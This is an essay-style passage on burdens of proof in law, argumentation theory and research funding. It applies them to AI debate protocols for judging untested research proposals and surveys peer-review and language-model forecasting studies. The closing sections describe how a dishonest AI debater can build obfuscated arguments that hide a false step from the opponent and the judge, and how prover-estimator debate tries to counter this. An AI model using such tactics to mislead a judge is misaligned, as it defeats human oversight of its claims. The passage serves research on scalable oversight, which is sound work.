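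Caution sometimes favours acting. Walton describes a doctor in an emergency who can't tell whether a patient's life is in danger. If the downsides of acting are acceptable, the doctor should presume the patient's life is in danger and act. Anyone who wants to wait has the burden of proof, even though waiting would leave things as they are.

People also ask for more evidence when a claim is improbable. Someone who announces cold fusion, or says that the Crimean War was faked, owes more of an argument than someone who doubts it. Aijaz and colleagues explain this partly by efficiency, since nobody has time to investigate every such claim. Some conspiracy theories can't be refuted, so asking the doubter to refute them would be pointless. However, the asserter may be able to equalize the burden without proving the claim, just by saying that the information came from an expert.

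Dare and Kingsbury are less willing to put a heavier burden of proof on new theories. The established view may simply have met the same standard earlier, so its supporters can point to work already done. As a warning, they cite Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who began reporting a link between a bacterium and stomach ulcers in 1983, when doctors blamed acid. A gastroenterology society rejected Marshall's report for its annual meeting, one of only eight rejections among 67 submissions. A double-blind trial clearly showed the bacterium's role in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994.

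Dare and Kingsbury also give the best excuse for the delay. The existing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks and were remarkably safe, while the first widely used antibiotic had undisputed side effects. That is a fair reason to want strong evidence before changing a prescription, but not to keep Marshall's results off a conference programme, where a mistake would have taken up only a few minutes of the audience's time.

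Courts have never reduced these grounds to one. Stevens (2005), concurring in *Schaffer v. Weast*, called it common ground that no single principle settles every case. Walton's example of contributory negligence supports this. In some American states, an injured plaintiff had to prove that she had not been careless herself, while in other states and in England the defendant had to prove that she had been.

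### How the burden moves during a case

In law, a presumption can shift the burden of production without shifting the burden of persuasion. Under the US federal rule of evidence *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party a presumption disfavours must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it at the start.

Courts commonly presume that a person who has disappeared without explanation for more than seven years is dead. Suppose a woman claims on her missing husband's life insurance. She must persuade the court that he is dead, but there is no body. Once she proves the long absence, the insurer must produce some evidence that he is alive or lose on that issue. If it finds a witness who says he saw the man last spring, the court weighs all the evidence. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the wife loses, because the burden of persuasion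 never shifted to the insurer.

The burden of production can shift back and forth between the parties many times. The burden of persuasion matters only once the evidence is in, so there is little reason to shift it earlier. It can still fall on different sides for different issues in the same trial. Walton gives the example of the insanity plea, where the prosecution must prove guilt but the defendant must prove insanity.

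Sometimes a rule requires a party to prove something that nobody in that position could prove. Lawyers call this *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof. Suppose a company has a patent on a manufacturing process and a rival starts selling the same product. The company can't see into the rival's factory, so it can't show which process the rival used. A court can presume that the rival used the patented process unless the rival shows that it used another, or give the company a right to obtain the rival's records.

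Both remedies work because somebody has the evidence. A proposer who must prove that a method will work on AI systems nobody has built also faces a devil's proof, but neither remedy would help, because the critic doesn't have the evidence either. The judge would have to ask for something the debaters can supply, such as a reason to think the chance of success is above or below a stated figure.

### The formal model, step by step

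Calegari and Sartor's model of the self-defence case has two passes, each with its own rules. The first pass accepts an argument if every argument attacking it is rejected, rejects it if at least one argument attacking it is accepted, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

The second pass checks whether an undecided argument carries the burden of persuasion. If it does, the argument fails unless it outranks every counterargument that hasn't itself failed, including undecided ones. It also fails if any step leading to its conclusion is still in doubt. An argument on the favoured side survives unless a stronger argument defeats it or one of its own steps fails.

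Their malpractice example shows how two burdens can fit together. A patient has suffered harm, and the doctor is liable unless she was not negligent. She was not negligent if she followed the medical guidelines, but the evidence conflicts on whether she did. The first pass settles only that there was harm. Under the Italian rule in the example, the doctor must persuade the court that she was not negligent. Her argument depends on the disputed claim that she followed the guidelines, so the second pass rejects her argument. The court treats her as negligent, and the patient wins.

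The patient had the burden of proving liability as a whole but did not have to resolve the dispute about the guidelines. The model settles the burdens on individual steps before the conclusion, so the doctor had already lost on negligence when the patient's claim came up. The basic version leaves open whether the doctor followed the guidelines. An optional further pass would label the claim that she followed them as rejected too. A court can therefore hold a doctor negligent without believing that she broke the guidelines.

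This test is harsh for a proposer who has the burden. A critic of a five-step research plan can create a stand-off at any step, and a single stand-off defeats the plan. Calegari and Sartor leave different standards of proof to later work, so their model can't yet represent a 0.2 chance of success as sufficient when the threshold is 0.10.

### Does a burden turn ignorance into victory?

In *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992), Richard Gaskins argued that burdens of proof had damaged public argument. In Walton and Macagno's summary, he complains that more and more arguments take the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Gaskins traced how the US Supreme Court under Earl Warren had shifted burdens creatively to bring about social change. He saw the burden of proof as a shadowy device that skilled advocates use to turn a lack of knowledge into a win.

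Drawing on legal practice, Ronald Allen replied in 1994 that a court has to decide under uncertainty, so it must draw some conclusions from a lack of proof. The burden also sets the order in which the parties present their evidence. A standard such as "more likely than not" is transparent, since both sides know it before the trial begins.

Allen's reply is convincing for courts that publish their rules. It is much less convincing for a debate judge who was never told where the burden lies and applies a default out of habit. The debaters can anticipate that default only by learning from past verdicts what tends to win, so Gaskins's complaint fits this case rather well.

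In an argument from ignorance, someone infers that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Walton describes this as a step from not accepting a claim to accepting its opposite, and thinks it is often reasonable. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no sign that Bob is a spy, the investigators may conclude, for now, that he isn't one. Similarly, someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded can reasonably treat it as loaded while checking. People can act on these presumptions but should give them up when better evidence arrives.

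Walton distinguishes good arguments from ignorance and bad ones by looking at who has the burden of proof. For example, a customer claims that a dry cleaner lost her dress, but she has no receipt and the cleaner's books show no delivery. She has the burden, so the judge may rule against her because she hasn't proved that she left the dress there. She could not win by arguing that the cleaner hadn't proved she didn't.

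*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) applies the same Bayesian approach to arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery-slope arguments. Under this approach, the empty page in the dry cleaner's books is informative if he records nearly every delivery and close to worthless if he often forgets. This test is better than Walton's for deciding what to believe, because careless bookkeeping should matter even if the burden of proof stays on the customer.

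The pair also object to using legal burdens in ordinary argument, which they call a "hasty transference". A court must act, so it needs a threshold of proof, which depends on the utilities of the possible outcomes. People in a discussion may only want to raise or lower their confidence in a claim, and without a threshold, a burden of proof serves no purpose. Walton and Macagno answer that everyday disputes often have the same structure as trials, in which one person tries to establish a thesis and the other only has to cast doubt on it.

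Both descriptions can be true of AI debate, because a judge needs a burden of persuasion to turn a probability such as 0.2 into a vote, but not to report it.

### When one side really owes more

Dare and Kingsbury argue that unequal burdens of proof are legitimate far less often than people suppose. Their clearest examples of legitimate ones come from activities whose main aim isn't truth. A New Zealand court dismissed a marijuana charge even though the police had found the drug in the defendant's pocket, because the search was illegal. The presumption of innocence also protects people's rights, and a court can acquit someone without believing he is innocent. When people only want to know what is true, Dare and Kingsbury would generally have everyone support their claims equally well, except where an unequal burden helps to bring out the truth, as it does with tax records.

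Aijaz and colleagues accept much of this but think the phrase "burden of proof" covers two requirements. One is to have good enough evidence for what one thinks or does. The other is to provide evidence at a particular point in a discussion. They compare evidence to a visa, which a visitor to the United States needs throughout the stay but only sometimes has to show.

When people care only about truth, the requirement to have evidence is the same for both sides, because whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. That requirement becomes unequal when people must act and one kind of error is worse. The requirement to provide evidence is unequal much more often, even among people who care only about truth, because they have limited time. If a stranger says his name is Chris, making him prove it would waste time.

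A critic who says "Nobody has shown that this works" can therefore be right that the proposer should speak next but wrong about the verdict.

### Presumption in competitive debate

In policy debate, a contest for American school and college students, one team proposes a change to present policy and the other opposes it. By convention, presumption favours the status quo, so if neither team persuades the judge, the judge votes against the change. The opposing team may lose this advantage if it offers a counterplan, a rival policy of its own, because both teams are then proposing a change. Some judges then give the presumption to the original proposal, while others give it to whichever plan would change less.

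The same thing happens in the funding case if the critic stops defending refusal and says that the 10 units should go to a safe project. The critic can no longer claim to be leaving things alone and must show that the safe project is the better use of the money.

Contest rules are a poor guide to truth in other respects. Dare and Kingsbury quote guidelines from the Auckland Debating Association under which an argument, however weak, stands until the other side rebuts it, and adjudicators can't penalise an error that the opponents missed. These rules are sensible for comparing two teams' skill, but an AI judge following them would have to accept a false claim whenever the critic overlooked it.

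Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, that accounted for the audience's starting opinion by holding a vote before and after the speeches. The speaker who gained votes won. By that rule, a proposer who raised the judge's probability from 0.05 to 0.08 would beat a critic who changed nobody's mind. The rule rewards persuasion fairly, but if the threshold for spending the money is 0.10, the judge should still not spend it.

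### The funding request under each rule

In the original request, spending 10 units returns 100 if it succeeds, and the judge's prior is 0.2. The grounds for placing the burden of proof lead to different answers about who should bear it, and fairly small changes to the case can reverse most of those answers.

| Who should carry the burden? | Answer in the funding case | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
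| The party who asserts | The proposer, who says the direction is worth 10 units | The critic asserts that it will fail |
| The party who wants change | The proposer, if the money would otherwise stay unspent | The direction already has funding and the critic wants to end it |
| The party with easier access to the evidence | The proposer for unpublished pilot results; neither for results on future systems | Both debaters can read the same files |
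| The party whom it costs less to rule against wrongly | The critic, since a wrong refusal forgoes 90 units and a wrong grant loses 10 | Success would return less than 20 units |
| The party with the less probable claim | The proposer, if the question is whether the direction will work | The question is whether it is worth trying, which a prior of 0.2 already supports |

The rows don't deserve equal weight, though a simple count would favour the proposer's opponent. The costs and the probability determine whether funding is a good decision. Who asserted something, or who wants change, mostly helps settle who should speak first. The judge can use who has access to the evidence to decide whom to ask for a particular document.

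The judge could also split the burden, as the law does with self-defence. The proposer would have to describe the direction and produce any existing pilot results. The critic would then have to persuade the judge that the chance of success is below one in ten.

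## Why does the defender of an unproven research direction usually carry the burden?

The rules that courts and philosophers use to assign the burden of proof can conflict, but most of them place it on the defender of new research. In the funding case, the proposer makes a claim, asks for money and departs from current practice, which Whately's presumption favors. The proposer also has no result to show, because the claim is about the future, and similar directions have mostly failed. None of this applies to a critic who only recommends refusal.

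Of these five, only the failure rate bears directly on whether the direction will work, but a judge can easily treat them all as separate reasons for doubt. Suppose the judge's prior of 0.2 comes from a record of one success in every five similar directions. Those directions were also new and untested when proposed, so the figure already allows for both traits. If the judge then halves the odds because nobody has tested the method, and halves them again because it is unusual, the probability falls to about 0.06 before the critic has spoken, which is below the threshold of 0.10 that fits the case.

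The failure rate also depends on which directions count as similar. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that executives manage more than 3,000 ideas, on average, for each commercial success. Those ideas are a poor comparison for a worked-out research plan, because most of them were probably dropped before anyone had spent much on them. A judge who applied that rate anyway would have to refuse almost everything.

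### One sentence against months of work

The objection "Nobody has shown that this works" takes a few seconds to make, but answering it can require doing the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one research idea about language models. They spent 103 hours on average, even though these were small projects that a researcher could finish within three months. Answering the objection for a method meant for AI systems that nobody has built could take years.

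Short turns further disadvantage the proposer, because a critic can raise several objections in the space it takes to answer one. Under Calegari and Sartor's rules, a proposer who has the burden of proof loses if even one objection is unresolved.

Criticism may also influence reviewers more than praise does. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in two grant competitions at a US medical school, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw invented scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, and could then revise their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. The invented scores came without reasons, but evaluators who saw lower ones went back to the proposal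 and looked for further weaknesses.

The size of this asymmetry is uncertain. Evaluators who had given very high or very low scores could see disagreement in only one direction. Among the middle scores, where disagreement in both directions was possible, the simplest comparison gives nearly equal changes, a cut of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56. Comparing each evaluator's reviews with that evaluator's other reviews gives a larger gap, a cut of 0.91 and a rise of 0.51. *Peer review* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) found a similar asymmetry in a separate experiment with mock reviews, where a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did.

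### A rival who can meet the demand

Suppose a second proposer also asks for 10 units, to improve a monitoring method that developers already use. The improvement has a 0.9 chance of returning 15 units, and the proposer can test it on a standard benchmark by the end of the week. If the judge asks both proposers for evidence that their ideas work, only the second can produce it soon. A judge who funds whoever produces the evidence therefore chooses the worse investment, because the average net gain is 3.5 units for the monitoring project and 10 for the speculative direction.

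Early evidence can also mislead people who are judging finished work. Wang and Veugelers, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers tend to be recognized late and are less likely to be among the most cited over a short period. A funder who checks citations after two or three years would therefore tend to underrate them.

*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay on research funding, describes how funders have to decide before the knowledge exists, so they judge written accounts of an unknown future. Applicants copy the kinds of account that succeed more often, and over many rounds risky work becomes less common even though no funder has a policy against it. Debate training could have the same effect much faster, since the proposer learns directly from which accounts win.

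### Acceptance and pursuit

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between a scientist's accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, which requires evidence that it is true. Pursuing it means spending effort developing and testing it, which requires a reason to think the effort would be worthwhile. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, quote a later definition by Peter Achinstein, under which pursuing a hypothesis includes stating it precisely, working out its consequences and testing them, but doesn't include believing that it is true or even probable.

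Scientists can have good reason to work on a model that nobody should accept as a true description. For example, many physicists have had good reason to study the Ising model, a simplified picture of a magnet, although they know that it grossly distorts real magnets.

Reasons too weak to justify accepting a theory can still justify pursuing it. Analogies and rules of thumb are poor evidence that a theory is true, but a scientist with no test results may have little else to go on when choosing what to test. Nyrup, in a thesis on scientific reasoning, argues that the explanatory power of a hypothesis is mainly a reason to pursue it. Past success can't be the criterion for pursuit because, as *What Should We Do in Science?* points out, a new research programme cannot have much success before anybody has developed it.

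A judge who asks "Has it been shown to work?" is applying the standard for accepting a claim to a decision about whether to pursue a research direction. The answer is "no" for every untried direction, including those that would succeed, so it can't help the judge tell good untried directions from bad ones, and a judge who acts on it will reject them all.

To decide whether a research direction is worth pursuing, the judge would need to ask what the work could teach, how likely it is to do so and what it would cost. Duerr and Fischer take this approach from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who called it the economy of research. Peirce complained of an "overwhelming flood" of hypotheses, each expensive to check. The judge can weigh costs and benefits in absolute terms, to decide whether a direction is worth pursuing at all, or comparatively, to decide whether it is the best use of a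 limited budget. A critic who proposes a safe project instead is making a comparative argument.

This comparison should also include the value of a failure. Before the Higgs boson was discovered in 2012, physicists argued that the Large Hadron Collider would teach them a great deal whether it found the particle or ruled it out. The funding case assumed that a failure is worth nothing. If a clear failure were worth 5 units, perhaps because it would save other groups from trying the same thing, funding a direction that fails would lose only 5 units, and the threshold would fall from 0.10 to about 0.05.

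The standard for pursuing an idea can be harder to meet than the standard for accepting it. Duerr and Fischer object to treating the first as a weaker version of the second, because a proposer has to show that the idea is promising, not just that it hasn't been refuted. Many well-established claims would fail that test, since researchers would learn nothing from another experiment on them.

Proposers also confuse the two standards. Cabrera finds the same mistake on both sides of the long dispute over string theory, an approach to fundamental physics with little experimental support. Some critics accuse string theorists of betraying the scientific method, while some defenders want to broaden that method so that indirect arguments count as support for the theory. Cabrera thinks the defenders' arguments would work better as reasons to keep working on the theory. The proposer in the funding case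 would make the defenders' mistake by claiming that the direction will work, when the request depends only on whether it is worth trying.

### How grant reviewers treat novelty and risk

Boudreau and colleagues worked with a US medical school that was awarding grants for research on endocrine-related disease to test how experts score novel proposals. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores. Applicants and evaluators didn't know one another's identities. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its subject keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of medical papers.

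On a ten-point scale, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal. This estimate comes from the 689 scores for which the experimenters had full information about the applicant and the proposal. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for the drop. Among more conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

That figure depends heavily on statistical adjustment. The study randomly assigned evaluators to proposals but couldn't randomize how novel the proposals were, so the analysis had to control for the topic, the applicant's record and features of the text. Without controls, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects on average, in which case some of the penalty would be deserved.

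*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), a much larger study, examined 103,164 funding cycles of the R01, the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, between 1980 and 2015. It measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth. The renewal rate was 11.1 percentage points lower for the most disruptive research, 9.5 points lower for research with extreme outcomes, 6.9 points lower for investigators who had moved away from their earlier work, and 4.0 points lower for those who stood out most from others in their field.

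Novelty itself was associated with higher renewal rates in the same data, which seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues. The difference may arise because R01 investigators applying for renewal already have results from the first grant. Journal editors also judge finished work, and they seem to favor novelty. According to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and found that the more novel ones were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. The European Research Council, by contrast, funds plans. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* reports that applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win a grant there, even if they also had excellent publications.

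These results suggest that reviewers penalise novelty mainly when nobody has done the work yet. This reading is only plausible, because the studies measure novelty differently and cover different fields. It is consistent with reviewers reacting to missing evidence, which nobody can supply for a new direction at the proposal stage.

None of this proves that the penalties are too large. Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that risky projects may deserve extra scrutiny, but they give two reasons to think that reviewers penalize risk too heavily. The penalty tends to be steeper for more novel research, where exploration is most likely to be worthwhile. And when risky grants did win renewal, patents cited the resulting papers more often than those from safer grants, as would happen if risky grants had to meet a higher standard. But the citation result describes the average renewed grant, so the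 borderline refusals could still have been correct.

### How well language models judge research ideas

Language models have some ability to predict which research ideas will work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested whether models could pick the higher-scoring idea in each of 11,488 pairs drawn from public leaderboards. GPT-5 chose correctly 61.1% of the time, and a much smaller model that the researchers trained on past results reached 77.1%. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested a trained system on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the study, and the system was right 63.6% of the time.

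Newer models can also estimate how much an idea will help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models write 288 ideas for changing programs on eight machine-learning tasks, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted each result. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49).

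All five models underestimated the largest changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would underestimate the largest results, because they are usually partly luck, which no one can predict. The underestimates therefore need not reflect a bias against ambitious ideas. The published figures for Opus 5.5 imply that each additional unit of predicted improvement went with only about 0.8 units of actual improvement, so its forecasts of large gains were, if anything, slightly too high.

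All of these tests use results that arrive soon after somebody runs the experiment. They show that a model can be a fairly good judge of the monitoring project, but they give little evidence of how well it would judge a direction that will take ten years. Training a better judge has the same problem, because the training data come from ideas that somebody could check.

When models rate whole proposals, the results are less encouraging. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that language models tend to rate the novelty of research ideas as "medium", even when their reasoning resembles that of human experts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models' reviews focused too much on technical validity, and less on novelty than expert reviews did. That would hurt an untested direction, because nobody can yet confirm its technical validity.

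*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) compared models' scores for 1994 fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Council with the expert reviewers' scores. The models did worse than the experts, though Sandström suggests they could help sort applications or break ties. The sample was small and old, and the models were medium-sized and available for anyone to download, so stronger models may do better.

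Si and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether ratings of research ideas hold up once the ideas are carried out. They used 43 ideas, 19 written by human experts and 24 by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts scored the ideas on a ten-point scale before anyone worked on them, and other experts scored the finished projects without knowing who had written the idea.

| Average score | Before the work | After the work |
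|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas well above the human ones before the work was done and slightly below them afterwards. When each project counts once, the final gap is small enough to be chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is not. Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to excite them less afterwards. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, whose ideas may hold up better. The reviewers' difficulty is harder to dismiss, because even experienced researchers couldn't tell from a written plan which ideas would disappoint them.

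### The case for leaving the burden on the proposer

These results give a judge good reason to distrust an attractive proposal from a language model, especially in debate training, where the proposer may be rewarded years before anyone finds out whether the direction works. Human advocates are also unreliable. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that researchers may be overconfident about their own projects, in which case a funder who holds them back is useful.

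Even the enthusiasm of somebody with no personal stake may be worth little. Some funders have tried a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested the reasoning behind it on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, those with the highest average scores would have ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than those with a single unusually keen reviewer. The papers with one keen reviewer did about as well as papers drawn by lottery. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and these were finished papers rather than proposals, but the result is evidence against the idea that a lone believer sees what the panel has missed.

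A low threshold also encourages vague promises. The threshold of 0.10 in the funding case depends on both debaters accepting that success would return 100 units. If the proposer could claim a return of 1,000 without defending it, the threshold would fall to 0.01, and a direction with a 2% chance of success would pass. The critic couldn't disprove the larger figure either. A proposer could make up for poor odds by claiming a larger return, and training would reward whichever model claimed the largest. The judge should therefore make the proposer defend the size of the return, even if the critic has to argue about the probability.

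A language model can also produce hundreds of research ideas in the time it takes a person to check one. If each idea stood until a critic refuted it, critics would soon run out of time and the funder would run out of money. Where only one proposal in twenty succeeds, an unsupported proposal starts with a 0.05 chance of success, which is below the threshold of 0.10, so it is right to put the burden on its defender.

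### When the usual burden misfires

Placing the burden on the defender leads to the wrong verdict when the chance of success is low but still above the threshold, and the evidence the judge wants could not exist yet. The original funding case meets both conditions, so a critic's claim that most such directions fail is not, on its own, a sufficient reason to refuse.

Demanding a more convincing proposal doesn't help if reviewers can't tell which proposals will succeed. Wang cites an analysis of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants, in which reviewers' rankings were barely better than chance at predicting which grants would produce a highly cited paper. Wang also cites an Australian study in which 59% of the 620 funded proposals would sometimes have been rejected by different reviewers. A funder who raises the standard under these conditions may mostly be selecting for better-written proposals.

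When a US stimulus law gave the same heart, lung and blood institute extra money, the institute funded 165 grants that had fallen below its normal cut-off, along with 458 that had met it. Wang reports that the two groups had similar citation impact per dollar, with no statistically clear difference, although the extra grants were shorter and had smaller budgets. This suggests that the institute could have set its cut-off somewhat lower without getting less for its money. The extra grants were probably near misses, though, so the comparison is little help in judging the weakest proposals.

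Everyone can see the loss when a funded direction fails, but usually nobody finds out when a funder rejects one that would have worked. Rejection can also keep the critic's objection true, because untested directions remain unproven. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject, along with the lines of research behind them.

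## Which defaults are built into AI debate protocols?

Grant panels may refuse untested ideas out of habit, but an AI debate needs written rules. These rules, called the protocol, set who speaks, what each debater may do and how the judge reaches a verdict. They often also determine who loses when neither side makes its case, even if the designers never mention a burden of proof. None of the designers wrote their rules with grant applications in mind, so applying them to the request for 10 units is an extrapolation.

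### OpenAI's rules: an argument stands until somebody finds a flaw

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as the debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe how an honest debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics problem while a dishonest one defended a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free discussion didn't work reliably, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from weak points. The team therefore wrote stricter rules:

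1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write a short supporting argument at the same time, made up of two to four smaller claims.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If the debaters still dispute any objections, the next round is about one of them, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
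5. When they have nothing left to dispute or the rounds run out, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

Barnes and colleagues assume that a debater's argument is correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. The opponent therefore has the burden of production. Once the opponent raises a specific objection, the burden moves to the first debater. If that debater doesn't challenge the objection, the judge assumes that it is probably valid.

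These rules suit the funding request fairly well. Suppose the proposer argues that one in five similar directions has worked, that success would return 100 units, and that the direction is therefore worth 10. The critic objects, "Nobody has shown that this works." The proposer can concede this and keep all three claims, having never said that anyone had. To win, the critic has to attack one of the claims, for instance by arguing that the true success rate is one in twenty. The debaters would then spend the next round on the record of similar directions, where both can produce evidence. But the same default protects an inflated estimate of the return.

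Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that a conceded objection is probably valid, but they were "pretty sure" that this instruction was wrong. Suppose an honest debater with a 90% chance of winning faces a weak objection. If she challenges it, the whole debate depends on that one point, and her chance of winning is 85%. If she would still have an 88% chance after conceding it, she should concede. The judge would then assume that the objection is probably valid, even though it had only a 15% chance of succeeding.

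Barnes and colleagues also noticed that debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack the other side's framework. Often the dishonest debater had broken the problem down misleadingly and then made individually true claims. The team therefore had both debaters build a case as well as attack one. Whately gave nearly the opposite advice when he warned speakers who had the presumption not to offer weak arguments of their own. A critic who only finds fault with the funding request may leave the judge thinking about how much the direction could return rather than what else 10 units could buy.

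Another rule lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate and show the judge the answers. The copy has no access to later arguments, so it can't tailor its definitions to them. The critic could use this rule to find out whether "works" means a published result or a method that developers adopt, before deciding which part of the proposal to attack.

The team didn't expect debate to work when a debater has empirical evidence but no explanation. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, for example, because videos showed what the toy does but their debaters couldn't explain why. The best support for the funding request is evidence of this kind, a track record with a success rate of one in five.

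### Flaws that neither debater can find

The assumption that an unrefuted argument is correct depends on the opponent's ability to find flaws. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side argued from a principle of fluid dynamics, and Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often deliberately construct what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but the argument has many steps, only a few of them are wrong, and neither debater knows which. In their simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, an enormous number used in cryptography, has any prime factors. A quick test proves that it does, but finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater picks a number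 X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor the number.

Repeatedly splitting a false claim into supporting claims makes the flaw harder to find. In a version of this tactic that uses formal logic, each false claim rests on two supporting claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 claims, one of which is false. An opponent who checks one of them at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

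The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments are long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics problems, one had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one.

A critic's silence counts in favour of a claim only if the critic would probably have found a flaw had there been one. Part of the problem Barnes and Christiano describe is that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw. With an obfuscated argument, the critic will almost certainly find nothing specific whether the conclusion is true or false. The likelihood ratio of the silence is then close to 1, so the default determines the verdict.

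A long research plan can have the same structure even if nobody means to deceive. Both debaters may be confident that some step in a ten-year programme will go wrong, but neither can say which. If the protocol lets unrefuted arguments win, the plan gets funded.

A protocol that by default accepts arguments that might hide a flaw isn't sound, because false claims can win. If the judge rejected all such arguments, the protocol would be sound but no longer complete, because true claims that need long arguments would lose. This trade-off came up again in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which announced a protocol that reverses the default. Barnes wrote that the new protocol shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. When Jacob Pfau asked why, suggesting that she might already have known that they threaten only completeness,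 she replied that she had always seen it that way. The 2020 post was about how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and nothing in it denied that a judge could get soundness by ignoring anything suspicious.

I think Barnes is right about this. Changing the default changes which mistake the judge makes, but it doesn't help the judge tell the two kinds of argument apart.

### Prover-estimator debate: the proposer must find the error

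In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving announced, the critic doesn't have to find a flaw. The critic, whom they call the estimator, only says how probable each part of the argument is. The proposer, or prover, must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the full rules:

1. The proposer answers the question, and the critic states a probability that the claim at issue is true. The proposer gets a small reward that is larger, on average, if the critic thinks the answer is probably right.
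2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the proposer named, the proposer gains and the critic loses the same amount. If they imply the opposite, the proposer loses.
4. The proposer picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the new claim.
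5. In the last round, a human judge rules on whatever small claim is left, and this ruling tests the critic's final probability.

For example, suppose the critic gives the main claim a probability of 0.3, and the proposer says this is too low. If the critic then gives subclaims probabilities that imply 0.8 for the main claim, the proposer gains in proportion to the difference of 0.5. The stakes rise each round, so a lying critic who is caught late loses more than it gained from all its earlier lies.

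Suppose a dishonest proposer offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The critic can say that each is 90% likely to be true. Whichever one the proposer picks is probably true, so the critic's figure is off by only 0.1. If the proposer hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The proposer gains almost nothing, whereas the same argument would probably have won under OpenAI's rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the critic to a code reviewer, who can often tell where bugs are likely without finding any. The programmer then has to supply tests.

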